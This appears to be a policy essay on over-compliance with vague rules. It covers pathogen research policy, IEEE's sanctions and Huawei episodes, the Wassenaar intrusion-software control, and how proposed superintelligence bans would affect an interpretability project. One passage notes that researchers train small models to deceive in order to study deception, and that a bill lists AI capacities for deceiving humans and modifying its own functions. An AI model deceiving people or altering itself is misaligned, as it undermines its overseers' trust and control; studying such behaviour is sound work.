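The complaint about vague wording is harder to attribute to self-interest. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the text could complicate the rules instead of clarifying them. In September, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a RAND working paper, recommended that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding which research counts. Agencies could add such criteria to their guidance without revising the policy.

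### Predicted and observed effects

Institutions will have little time to use that guidance. The policy's introduction gives departments 180 days (until 16 January 2027) to issue it, but a later section gives funding agencies 120 days (until 17 November 2026) to issue guidance to institutions. NIH and Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) mention only the shorter deadline. The longer one may apply to each department's full procedures, since the new terms for grants and contracts are also due within 180 days.

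The lists of entities of concern are also due by 17 November, and the outside review body by 18 October. Neither the agency guidance nor the review body seems to have appeared by October 2026, and NIH will lift the suspension only when both exist. Universities have until 16 January to set up their committees and train their researchers. If agencies take the full 180 days, the committees will have to be ready on the day the guidance arrives. The lawyers on Mondaq advise institutions to begin now, which means writing procedures around terms that the agencies have not yet explained.

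Most warnings about a chilling effect are still predictions. In its 2025 letter, ASM wrote that the suspensions threatened to drive researchers out of some fields. Treatment Action Group warned that a policy as broad as NIH's interpretation would end many necessary studies "out of excess caution". Both had good evidence that NIH had stopped work, but neither named a university that had refused a project the rules allowed.

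There seems to be no documented refusal of that kind under the 2026 policy either. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because the policy is months old and abandoned proposals leave no record. The new attestations will show how often universities flag projects, but not how often scientists decide against applying. A fall in applications on drug resistance, relative to applications on the same microbes that involve none of the seven outcomes, would be better evidence that scientists are holding back. Such a fall would be hard to interpret for tuberculosis, where scientists have also watched NIH suspend their colleagues' grants for more than a year.

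## How companies and a publisher read sanctions and export rules

The evidence of over-compliance is much better for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American engineers' society that publishes scientific journals, than for universities under the 2026 pathogen policy. IEEE restricted foreign engineers' role in its journals in the early 2000s and again in 2019 because it feared breaking the law. Each time, a regulator eventually told IEEE that it could lift the restrictions. Between the two episodes, security companies faced a new export control on hacking tools, which led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a contest.

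### A payment for a conference in Tehran

IEEE co-sponsored a telecommunications conference in Tehran in September 2001 and agreed to handle credit card payments for registration. American banks questioned the payments, and lawyers advised IEEE that it was breaching US sanctions on Iran, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) reports that IEEE feared fines it could not afford and that some employees worried about going to jail.

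Besides stopping the payments, IEEE withdrew most benefits from its members in Iran. In November 2001 it told a regional officer that it would have no presence in Iran and some other countries, and that he should "respond to all requests negatively". In January 2002 it told Iranian members that print subscriptions were their only remaining benefit. They lost online access, IEEE e-mail addresses and conference discounts, and could no longer serve as volunteers. IEEE soon ruled out promoting them to its senior grades, and it closed its Iranian section and student branches. Members in Cuba, Libya and Sudan lost services too.

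IEEE also stopped editing papers from these countries. Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004) says that IEEE still sent them out for peer review and printed about 30 Iranian papers in one year exactly as received. But a Los Angeles Times story carried by Dawn says that IEEE had also stopped peer review of Iranian papers, which in effect kept their authors from publishing.

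The legal question was whether editing is a service. US sanctions prohibited Americans from providing services to Iran, but a 1988 law known as the Berman Amendment prevents the president from restricting trade in information, including publications. OFAC's regulations did not apply this exemption to works that were unfinished at the time of the transaction, or to the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of a work. An American journal could therefore print a finished Iranian paper, but an editor who improved it might be providing an illegal service, and IEEE did not know whether correcting grammar counted as an improvement.

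### The cost of asking

IEEE met with OFAC in September 2002. In December it asked OFAC to confirm that peer review and editing were legal, or else to license them. OFAC had not replied more than nine months later, when IEEE's president explained the society's position in an open letter. Adler (2003), in *On Serving Members In Embargoed Countries*, wrote that a violation could bring fines and criminal penalties for the individuals involved as well as the society's officers. Those individuals could include IEEE's peer reviewers, who are volunteers.

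OFAC replied on 30 September 2003, allowing ordinary peer review but not copy editing. Suber (2003) published the main passage of the letter, in which OFAC wrote that reordering sentences, correcting grammar and replacing inappropriate words "may result in a substantively altered or enhanced product, and is therefore prohibited" without a licence. IEEE applied for a licence in October and meanwhile continued to print papers unedited.

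IEEE had been following its own cautious reading of the law until this reply, after which it was obeying the authority that could punish it, much as Fouchier did when he applied for a licence to publish his bird flu paper. Some members blamed IEEE for the ruling and told Miller, in *IEEE members furious*, that the society had pushed for it without consulting other scientific organisations, and that the ruling now bound them all. OFAC's director, Richard Newcomb, called it "a straight-up ruling" for people who had wanted his office's opinion.

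The members had a point, because most publishers had been editing Iranian papers without asking, and the official answer IEEE obtained left them worse off than the uncertainty had. IEEE itself could no longer claim that it had not known OFAC's view. Asking carries no risk in Baker and Raskolnikov's model, but the actor in that model never proceeds without approval.

### How other publishers responded

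Publishers responded to the same rules in very different ways.

| Publisher | Response in 2003–04 |
|---|---|
| IEEE | Printed papers unedited and applied for a licence |
| American Society for Microbiology (ASM) | Refused papers from Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan |
| American Chemical Society (ACS) | Suspended publication of papers from embargoed countries in November 2003, then resumed normal editing in February 2004 without a licence |
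| American Institute of Physics | Refused to comply |
| American Association for the Advancement of Science | Refused to comply |
| American Geophysical Union | Accepted papers from anywhere |

IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004) is the table's source for the two refusals. *Freedom to Publish* reports that most other publishers continued as before.

The ACS is the most informative case because it reversed its position. Its lawyers warned it about the ruling in November 2003, and it stopped publishing papers from embargoed countries while it studied the law. It had received 195 papers from Iran that year and published 60 of them. Robert Bovenschulte, its head of publications, said in February that the damage to the publishing programme had come to outweigh the risk of breaking the law. He expected to be "in good company" if the government prosecuted,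 although penalties could reach half a million dollars or ten years in prison.

In Democracy Now!'s *Publishers Face Prison For Editing Articles*, Bovenschulte also said that the ACS would not apply for a licence because applying would mean asking the government what to publish and how, which he thought violated the First Amendment. IEEE had no such objection to a licence, though it believed it did not need one.

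Part of the difference probably comes from IEEE's history with OFAC. A bank had already flagged one of IEEE's payments, IEEE had been in talks with the regulator for two years, and the ruling was addressed to IEEE. Its leaders were especially afraid of being caught "knowingly" in breach. This history does not explain why ASM, which had received no ruling, was stricter than IEEE.

ASM's policy went further than OFAC's. Wickware (2004), in *US pressures publishers to honor trade embargoes*, reported that ASM would not accept papers from the four countries, and that some of its editors were unhappy with this. OFAC had prohibited editing, but an American journal could still legally print an Iranian paper unedited. If ASM refused the papers because it feared penalties, this was over-compliance even on OFAC's strictest reading of the rules. ASM may also have refused them because it thought printing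 unedited papers would lower the quality of its journals.

### The ruling of April 2004

In February 2004 IEEE brought publishers and an OFAC official together in Washington. Howard Berman, the congressman who wrote the 1988 amendment, then wrote to OFAC that its restrictions were "patently absurd". He argued that correcting grammar and reordering sentences were integral to preparing a paper for publication, so the exemption should cover them.

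OFAC (2004) accepted most of this on 2 April. It decided that peer review was exempt because reviewers only point out problems, and the author chooses whether to fix them. Copy editing was exempt because it did not substantively change the paper and was necessary for publishing it. OFAC compared copy editing to translation and subtitling, which it already allowed. An American who worked closely enough with an Iranian scientist to become a co-author would still be providing a prohibited service. Export controls on technical information also still applied.

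OFAC presented this as a clarification. It reminded IEEE that in the September letter the agency had said only that editing "may" substantively alter a paper, stressing the word "may". But in the passage that Suber published, OFAC went on to write that such editing was "therefore prohibited", so a lawyer would have been right to read it as a ban on copy editing.

IEEE returned to normal editing immediately. Other publishers doubted that the ruling covered them, because it described IEEE's procedures in detail and theirs were different. A senior OFAC official told Physics Today that the ruling was "general" and applied to others in a similar position. The Association of American Publishers and two other groups were not persuaded. Their joint statement, *First Amendment problems remain in wake of latest OFAC pronouncement* (PEN America), objected that the ruling gave no assurance to publishers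 who worked with foreign authors in other ways. The newspaper industry asked OFAC separately about opinion articles.

In September 2004 publishers' and authors' organisations sued OFAC. Miller's *Publishers sue US OFAC* describes their claim that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring a licence for substantive editing. In December, before the case was decided, OFAC issued a general licence, which anyone can use without applying. OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2004) expressly permits substantive editing and collaboration on written works. It excludes dealings with the governments of Cuba, Sudan and Iran but does not count universities and research institutes as part of them, so it covers most academic authors.

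Treasury suggested that publishers had misunderstood its guidance. Feder (2005), in *Publishing Restrictions Eased, but Not Rescinded*, quotes Stuart Levey, a Treasury under secretary, as saying that "some" had interpreted the earlier guidance as discouraging the publication of dissidents, the opposite of what Treasury wanted. This criticism is fair to the publishers who refused papers outright, since the guidance never required that, but less fair to IEEE, which had asked a precise question and followed the answer.

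The publishers were only partly satisfied. They welcomed the new freedom but did not accept that OFAC had any power to grant it, and they worried that OFAC might change the rules again. They had also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the lawsuit.

### Restoring the members' services

IEEE's members had lost their services in January 2002, and the April ruling did not restore those services. More than 5,000 people signed a petition against the restrictions, and most of IEEE's roughly 1,800 Iranian members left. In July 2004, IEEE wrote to OFAC about membership activities.

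IEEE restored most of the services in October, according to Miller's *IEEE restores services*. OFAC (2005) did not answer the July letter until the following May, so official advice on membership cannot be the reason for the change. IEEE may have felt safer after winning the argument about editing.

Michel Gevers, a Belgian engineer who organised the petition, thought that IEEE had given way because thousands of members were angry and many were threatening not to renew. His announcement, *Great news* (Gevers, 2004), said that IEEE had imposed the lifted restrictions "on its own initiative", but accepted that the law almost certainly required the few that remained. He was campaigning against the policy, and his account may underrate the legal doubt, since providing an e-mail address is more obviously a service than correcting a paper's punctuation.

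If Gevers is right, IEEE had been over-complying for almost three years, and the members harmed most could stop it only because members elsewhere supported them. A rejected job applicant or a student left off a project seldom has support on the scale of a petition signed by 5,000 colleagues.

### Huawei's engineers and peer review

The second episode was much shorter. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. On 29 May IEEE barred employees of these companies from parts of its peer review and editorial work. It lifted the ban on 2 June.

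IEEE's lawyers were now dealing with export controls instead of sanctions. In a statement quoted in *No ban*, IEEE said the rules restricted the listed companies' part in activities "not generally open to the public", including some aspects of peer review. Presumably IEEE reasoned that a manuscript under review, unlike a published paper, is available to only a few people. If the manuscript contained controlled technology, sending it to a Huawei engineer might count as an export to a listed company.

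The fundamental research exclusion was an obvious argument against IEEE's caution, since few documents show an intention to publish as clearly as a manuscript submitted to a journal. But some papers come from product development rather than fundamental research, which may be why IEEE was cautious.

When IEEE imposed the ban, it asked the government for clarification. The Commerce Department told IEEE that the export controls did not apply to its publication activities, according to an IEEE statement reported by the South China Morning Post (2019). Moura (2019) told members in *A message from the IEEE President* that the society had acted quickly to protect volunteers and members from legal risk and possibly large penalties.

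This is a clear case of over-compliance, because IEEE restricted lawful conduct and the society's president said the reason was fear of penalties. The only weakness in the evidence is that the public knows the regulator's answer only from IEEE.

Besides the clarification, IEEE faced protests from Chinese academics, and the China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with the society, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. IEEE might have looked for a way to lift its restriction even without the clarification, but the clarification let it do so without legal risk. It is unclear whether other publishers placed similar limits on Huawei's staff.

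IEEE restricted people first and asked the regulator afterwards, as it had in 2002. This does little harm if the regulator answers within a few days, but in the earlier episode IEEE waited 16 months for a favourable ruling after formally asking about editing.

### A control on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Each member then writes the controls into its own law. In December 2013 the group added to its control list tools for "intrusion software", programs that secretly get into a computer or phone. The main target was spyware that companies sold to governments. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) describes the new controls as also covering internet monitoring centres.

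The wording covered more than spyware. It applied to systems, equipment, components and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Security companies use such tools to test their own and their customers' defences. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal*, the security company Symantec complained that the control treated all these tools as hacking tools with "nefarious purposes". A spyware seller and a company that tests a bank's defences may use similar software, so a rule that describes the software will cover both.

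The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft of the American rule on 20 May 2015. It proposed licence requirements, a definition of intrusion software and a letter in which applicants would explain what their product could do (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015). BIS would judge most applications case by case, taking human rights into account. Many of the products were already under encryption controls, which would continue to apply.

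The draft also covered deemed exports, so a security company might need a licence before its engineers could discuss a controlled tool with a foreign colleague. Four members of Congress objected that European Union countries had not applied the control this way.

### What companies told BIS

The companies had until 20 July 2015 to comment, and nearly all software and technology firms objected. The trade association BSA (2015), whose members included Apple, IBM and Microsoft, predicted that these companies would need thousands of licences and would find it harder to identify and fix security flaws. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies formed a coalition to oppose the draft.

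Google (2015) wanted global companies to be able to share information about intrusion software with their own engineers in any country. It asked BIS for a simple flowchart showing when a company needed a licence, and said it found the controls confusing even with a team of lawyers. It also argued that the underlying problem was the Wassenaar text, which only the member governments could change.

These companies would have had to pay for the licences, so their predictions should be discounted somewhat. But Privacy International, which was concerned about the spread of spyware, also found that the draft lacked strong and clear protection for security research. Garfield (2016) took a similar position for the industry in *Wassenaar*, testimony to Congress that supported the human rights aim but raised significant concerns about the means.

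BIS tried to answer the objections with a list of frequently asked questions. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that its answers still left the rule too broad and too vague (Bratus, 2015). An agency can reassure a company by explaining how it intends to apply a rule, but a cautious lawyer will also want to know what the text would allow a later official to do.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* reported in September 2015 that BIS had gone back to prepare a new draft. The 2015 version therefore never bound anyone in the United States. The companies' comments are good evidence of how corporate lawyers read an unclear text, but they contain forecasts of harm rather than cases of over-compliance.

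### Hewlett-Packard and the Tokyo contest

Japan already had its own version of the control. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard (HP) confirmed that it would not sponsor Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest for researchers to find flaws in phones, at a Tokyo security conference that November. HP's Zero Day Initiative normally received the contestants' findings and passed them to the makers of the affected products to fix.

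The legal problem was the transfer of findings across borders. Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that findings would go from a researcher to HP and then to a manufacturer in real time. If each transfer needed a licence, HP could hardly apply for one during a two-day contest, and it couldn't apply earlier because nobody knew what the contestants would find. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes HP blaming the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses".

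Threatpost reported that HP withdrew its sponsorship after consulting its own legal staff, and that it had sponsored a similar contest in Vancouver that spring. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million researching the rules (Goodin, 2015, *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*). IEEE had narrowed what it did while it waited for a regulator, but HP left altogether. Sponsoring one contest was a small part of HP's business, while peer review is central to a scientific publisher.

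It is hard to say whether HP was over-complying, because no ruling from the Japanese regulator seems to be public. If Japanese law required a licence for each transfer, HP read it correctly, and the fault was in a rule that made a useful activity impossible. If the law allowed the transfers, HP gave up a lawful contest out of caution. Ruiu called HP's withdrawal the first real research casualty of the new wording, but he did not blame the company, given "typical Japanese government bureaucracy". In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, Ruiu (2015) announced that the contest would go ahead and asked for other sponsors. He was evidently less worried than HP, though he also had much less to lose.

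In December 2017 the Wassenaar members revised the control to exempt exchanges of technical information for reporting security flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The exemption for reporting flaws is close to what HP had needed in Tokyo.

The contest returned to Tokyo a month before the revision, so the revision cannot explain the return. Gorenc (2017), in *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, announced that the Zero Day Initiative would hold it on 1 and 2 November with more than $500,000 in prizes. The organisers may have found a way to handle the transfers, or their lawyers may have become less worried as the rule grew familiar. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that companies dropped because of the 2013 wording or resumed after the revision, so the rule's effect on research is largely unknown.

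### More enforcement and less advice

BIS imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that too many companies had treated export controls as a cost of doing business. He asked for an enforcement budget of $301 million, up from $122 million.

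A few large cases account for much of the increase. In the 2025 financial year, BIS collected about $108 million in civil penalties from 53 cases, $95 million of it from one company, Cadence Design Systems. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. Kessler also said that administrative penalties had already doubled in 2026, but a single settlement of $252 million would be enough to do that.

BIS also sent 455 warning letters in the 2025 financial year, more than eight for every civil penalty. That would weaken the incentive to over-comply if most of the letters concerned honest mistakes, but the figures do not show how many did. A company's lawyers are more likely to hear about the Cadence case than about the letters, and Langevoort and Rasmussen would expect some lawyers to use it to exaggerate the legal risk.

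Two recent cases give lawyers reason not to trust their own reading of the rules. The first ended in the $252 million settlement. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, sent machines to South Korea for assembly and testing and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that BIS rejected the argument, borrowed from customs law, that enough work on a product in another country can change its legal origin. BIS set the penalty at twice the value of the sales, the legal maximum.

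The second case involved a much smaller company, Lambda Research, which makes optical design software. In October 2026 it agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. It had sold software to listed companies, including Huawei's Japanese arm, and one customer could still download updates after it was added to the list. Most foreign customers can buy this kind of software without a licence. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) says that Lambda had tried informally to understand the rules, but that BIS increased the penalty because the company had no written procedures, no trained staff and no timely legal advice.

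Both companies did too little to comply, according to BIS. But a small company that reads about Lambda has an incentive to over-comply by dropping any customer that looks likely to join the Entity List, even while sales to it are still legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Investigations* points out that many violations require no intent, so a company cannot rely on having meant well. It can reduce the penalty by reporting itself. The engineering company Exyte did so and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was more than $5 million.

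Official advice would help a company that is unsure of the rules, but it may be getting harder to obtain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose, and that a bill in Congress could raise fines further. In *Mind the Gap* on 9 November 2026, Powers presented four steps that experts from CSIS and the University of Georgia had proposed to keep the compliance burden manageable. The experts describe a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry.

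In Craswell and Calfee's terms, this raises the penalty without making the legal limit any clearer, which should lead companies that intend to comply to stay further within it. There is no comparable evidence yet that companies are refusing more lawful sales. Kessler has also asked for money to hire engineers and other technical experts for BIS's licensing side, who might answer companies' questions faster.

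A company can apply for a licence to sell to a customer on the Entity List, but it can seldom count on getting one. BIS reported granting only 16 new licences for sales to companies on the list in the last three quarters of 2025.

On 16 November 2026 BIS added controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that let customers use their computing power remotely, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies that rent out computing power will have to decide which customers the rule affects, and some will have to do so before BIS has answered any questions about it.

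## What a ban on superintelligence would ask of universities and firms

No country is known to have banned the development of superintelligence, so no compliance office has had to apply such a ban. Supporters of a ban have produced a one-sentence public statement, several bills and a long draft treaty. The bills and the treaty are detailed enough to test on a project that a university might realistically propose.

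### The Statement and its two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent in agreement and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo.

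The Statement calls for a law but has no legal force. It names no regulator or penalty and gives no method for deciding when scientists agree or when the public has consented. A university that dropped a project because of it would be acting on principle or protecting its reputation, and neither counts as over-compliance. The Institute also argues that AI tools could bring great benefits without superintelligence. Legislators would have to decide how to distinguish such tools from superintelligence.

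### The American bill

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* in early September that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September.

The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to file plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

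*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Organisations would face a "corporate death penalty". The summary leaves open what that would mean for a university, which has no shareholders and may belong to a state.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the two versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

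### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text for a ban. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

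The draft limits training and research. Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model over large amounts of data. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
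| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site for any training run in the monitored band and approve the work in writing. The developer would have to give a coalition technical body all the training code and supervised access to all the data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

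The article on research restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes methods that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train a general-purpose model, ways to train models outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A research controls division would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments must monitor it. Member governments could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. National laws would presumably apply the same rules to universities, where they would cover most of a professor's work.

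Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could contain restricted research with existing laws, such as the American rule on deemed exports. If they did, the offices that now decide whether a foreign student may repair a fermenter would also have to decide what the student may learn about training algorithms.

### One model under three kinds of rule

Suppose a university group studies interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model. It wants to train its own language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), saving copies along the way so that it can watch abilities form. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters:

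6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

In 2023, Meta released a model of this size, trained on about as much text. The group is therefore years behind the frontier, and its compliance office can look up how a similar model behaves.

#### A definition based on capability

The bill's sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. Their announcement, reposted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". An officer could clear the project under that wording in an afternoon. The one-page summary is broader, covering a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks".

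This gives the officer more to worry about. Small models can already match many people at translation or general knowledge, and the summary doesn't say which people to compare them with or how many tasks make a broad range. The group also plans to publish its model, so the officer has to consider what others could turn it into. The project is almost certainly still allowed, but approving it requires a forecast, much as the definition of DURC requires of committees. The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, which suggests that an honest mistake would not lead to prison, but a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on the word "attempts".

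The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The deception criterion is awkward for universities and firms because researchers who want to detect deception sometimes train a small model to deceive, and almost any chatbot will write a convincing lie if asked. The sponsors presumably have far more powerful systems in mind, but the control on intrusion software also affected people its drafters had not meant to cover.

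#### A limit on computation

The group can work out its computation before it starts. Landes reports that the American pause would apply to systems trained on more than 10²⁵ operations. The university's run is less than 1 per cent of that, so the office could approve it after one line of arithmetic. (An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced system as one trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.)

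Under the MIRI draft, the group would clearly need approval, because the run is about a twelfth of the banned size and more than eight times the size at which monitoring begins. If the group has invented a training method that makes the model easier to understand, that method will not be on the approved list. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence that restricted research had taken place.

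The group could avoid all this by training on 200 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion, which would reduce the run to 8.4 × 10²¹ operations but leave it with a worse model to study. If the motive were to save paperwork, this would not be over-compliance, because the group would have no doubt about the law.

Numerical limits can still leave doubt about what counts as one training run. Researchers often repeat a run from different random starting points to check that a result is not an accident. Twelve copies of this model would take about 1.01 × 10²⁴ operations in total, just over the banned level. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which researchers train many versions of a model to find good settings, so an officer could reasonably wonder whether the twelve copies count as one run or twelve. A wrong answer would be serious because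 the draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence.

People also disagree about what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that some would count only a model's initial training, while others would include later refinement and use.

#### A ban on research that contributes to superintelligence

The hardest wording for the university's interpretability group is the draft's restriction on methods that "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to teach a model an ability. The group is not trying to make AI more capable, but learning how a model acquires an ability may also reveal such a method. The draft expressly permits research for particular applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Interpretability research on a general-purpose model does not fit easily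 into that exemption. The technical body can authorise exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, but the article on research does not mention safety work.

The office would also have to decide before there were results. Scher and colleagues expect some researchers to come across restricted findings by accident, and propose that each government set up a secure way to report and contain them. That might reassure a professor, but a doctoral student might wonder whether a good idea in the third year could make a thesis unpublishable.

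The office could at least ask for advice, because the research controls division would have to answer questions from researchers and organisations about the boundaries. But the draft sets no deadline for answers, and IEEE's long wait for OFAC shows that delays can matter a lot. An answer might also become outdated, because the head of the technical body could change a threshold or a research boundary immediately for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. The change could become permanent if the United States and China approved it.

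The same wordings look quite different to a company that trains the most powerful models.

| Wording | University group | Company at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds humans across most domains | Allowed | Doubtful, because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do |
| Matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or easily could | Probably allowed, with some doubt | Existing products might already qualify |
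| Has precursor characteristics | Doubtful for studies of deception | Doubtful for many new models |
| Pause above 10²⁵ operations | Allowed | Clearly covered if the run is larger |
| Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Largest runs clearly banned |
| Ban on research towards superintelligence | Seriously doubtful | Mostly clear, because it openly works on making general-purpose models better |

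The last row should worry anyone drafting a ban, because a company that aims to build more capable general models will know that the research restriction applies to it, but the interpretability group won't know whether it does.

### How firms have responded to AI rules so far

Companies' responses to existing AI rules offer only a little evidence of how they would behave under a ban, and most of it concerns product releases. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the European Union, citing uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. A month later Meta said the EU would not get its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text), and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

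Both companies gave doubt as their reason, which meets one part of the test for over-compliance. The rest of the test is harder to apply, because there was no ruling that either release would have been lawful, and because withholding a popular product is also a way to put pressure on a regulator. One dispute was over the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, and Meta's was over data protection and its use of Europeans' posts for training, so neither was mainly about a law on AI.

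The Chinese example looks more like a response to a definite rule. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as China's new rules on humanlike AI services approached. These took effect on 15 July and were aimed at that kind of service, so companies had less reason to doubt that the rules applied. But if the two companies could have legally kept the agents by changing them, they may have disabled them out of doubt, or just to save the cost of compliance.

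### The objection that a ban would stop useful research

A critic of a ban could use the interpretability project to argue that vague wording would stop people the ban was not meant to stop. The NIH suspensions show that this can happen, since a policy aimed at dangerous viruses halted many studies of tuberculosis drugs. Some people who want tighter control of AI are also wary of a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

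Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope that their restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, although it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers and image recognition.

They suggest that governments begin enforcement with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. It is difficult to see how a government could use that caution to scare people away from restricted research without also scaring them away from related research that is allowed.

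Universities that dropped safety research out of fear would do particular harm here, because they could prolong the ban. The Statement would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until the field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a record of success over several years. Interpretability research could help produce the evidence needed to end the ban.

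#### Few organisations are near the frontier

Supporters can answer that hardly anyone would come close to the ban's limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Reaching even the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident.

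That answer is good for the limits on training but weaker for the limits on research, because many more people have to check whether a rule covers them than it covers. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, a scientist studying mould on strawberries has to attest that the work is not dangerous. A badly designed AI ban could require the same of every computer science department.

#### Computation can be measured

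Supporters can also point out that an AI ban could use a measure the pathogen rules lack, the amount of computation used to train a model. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* treat this as an "initial filter" for models that may be risky. Legislators could build on this by exempting every project below a set amount of computation, whatever its subject. The 2026 pathogen policy similarly exempts purely computational work from its prohibition, though an AI ban could not exempt computation as such.

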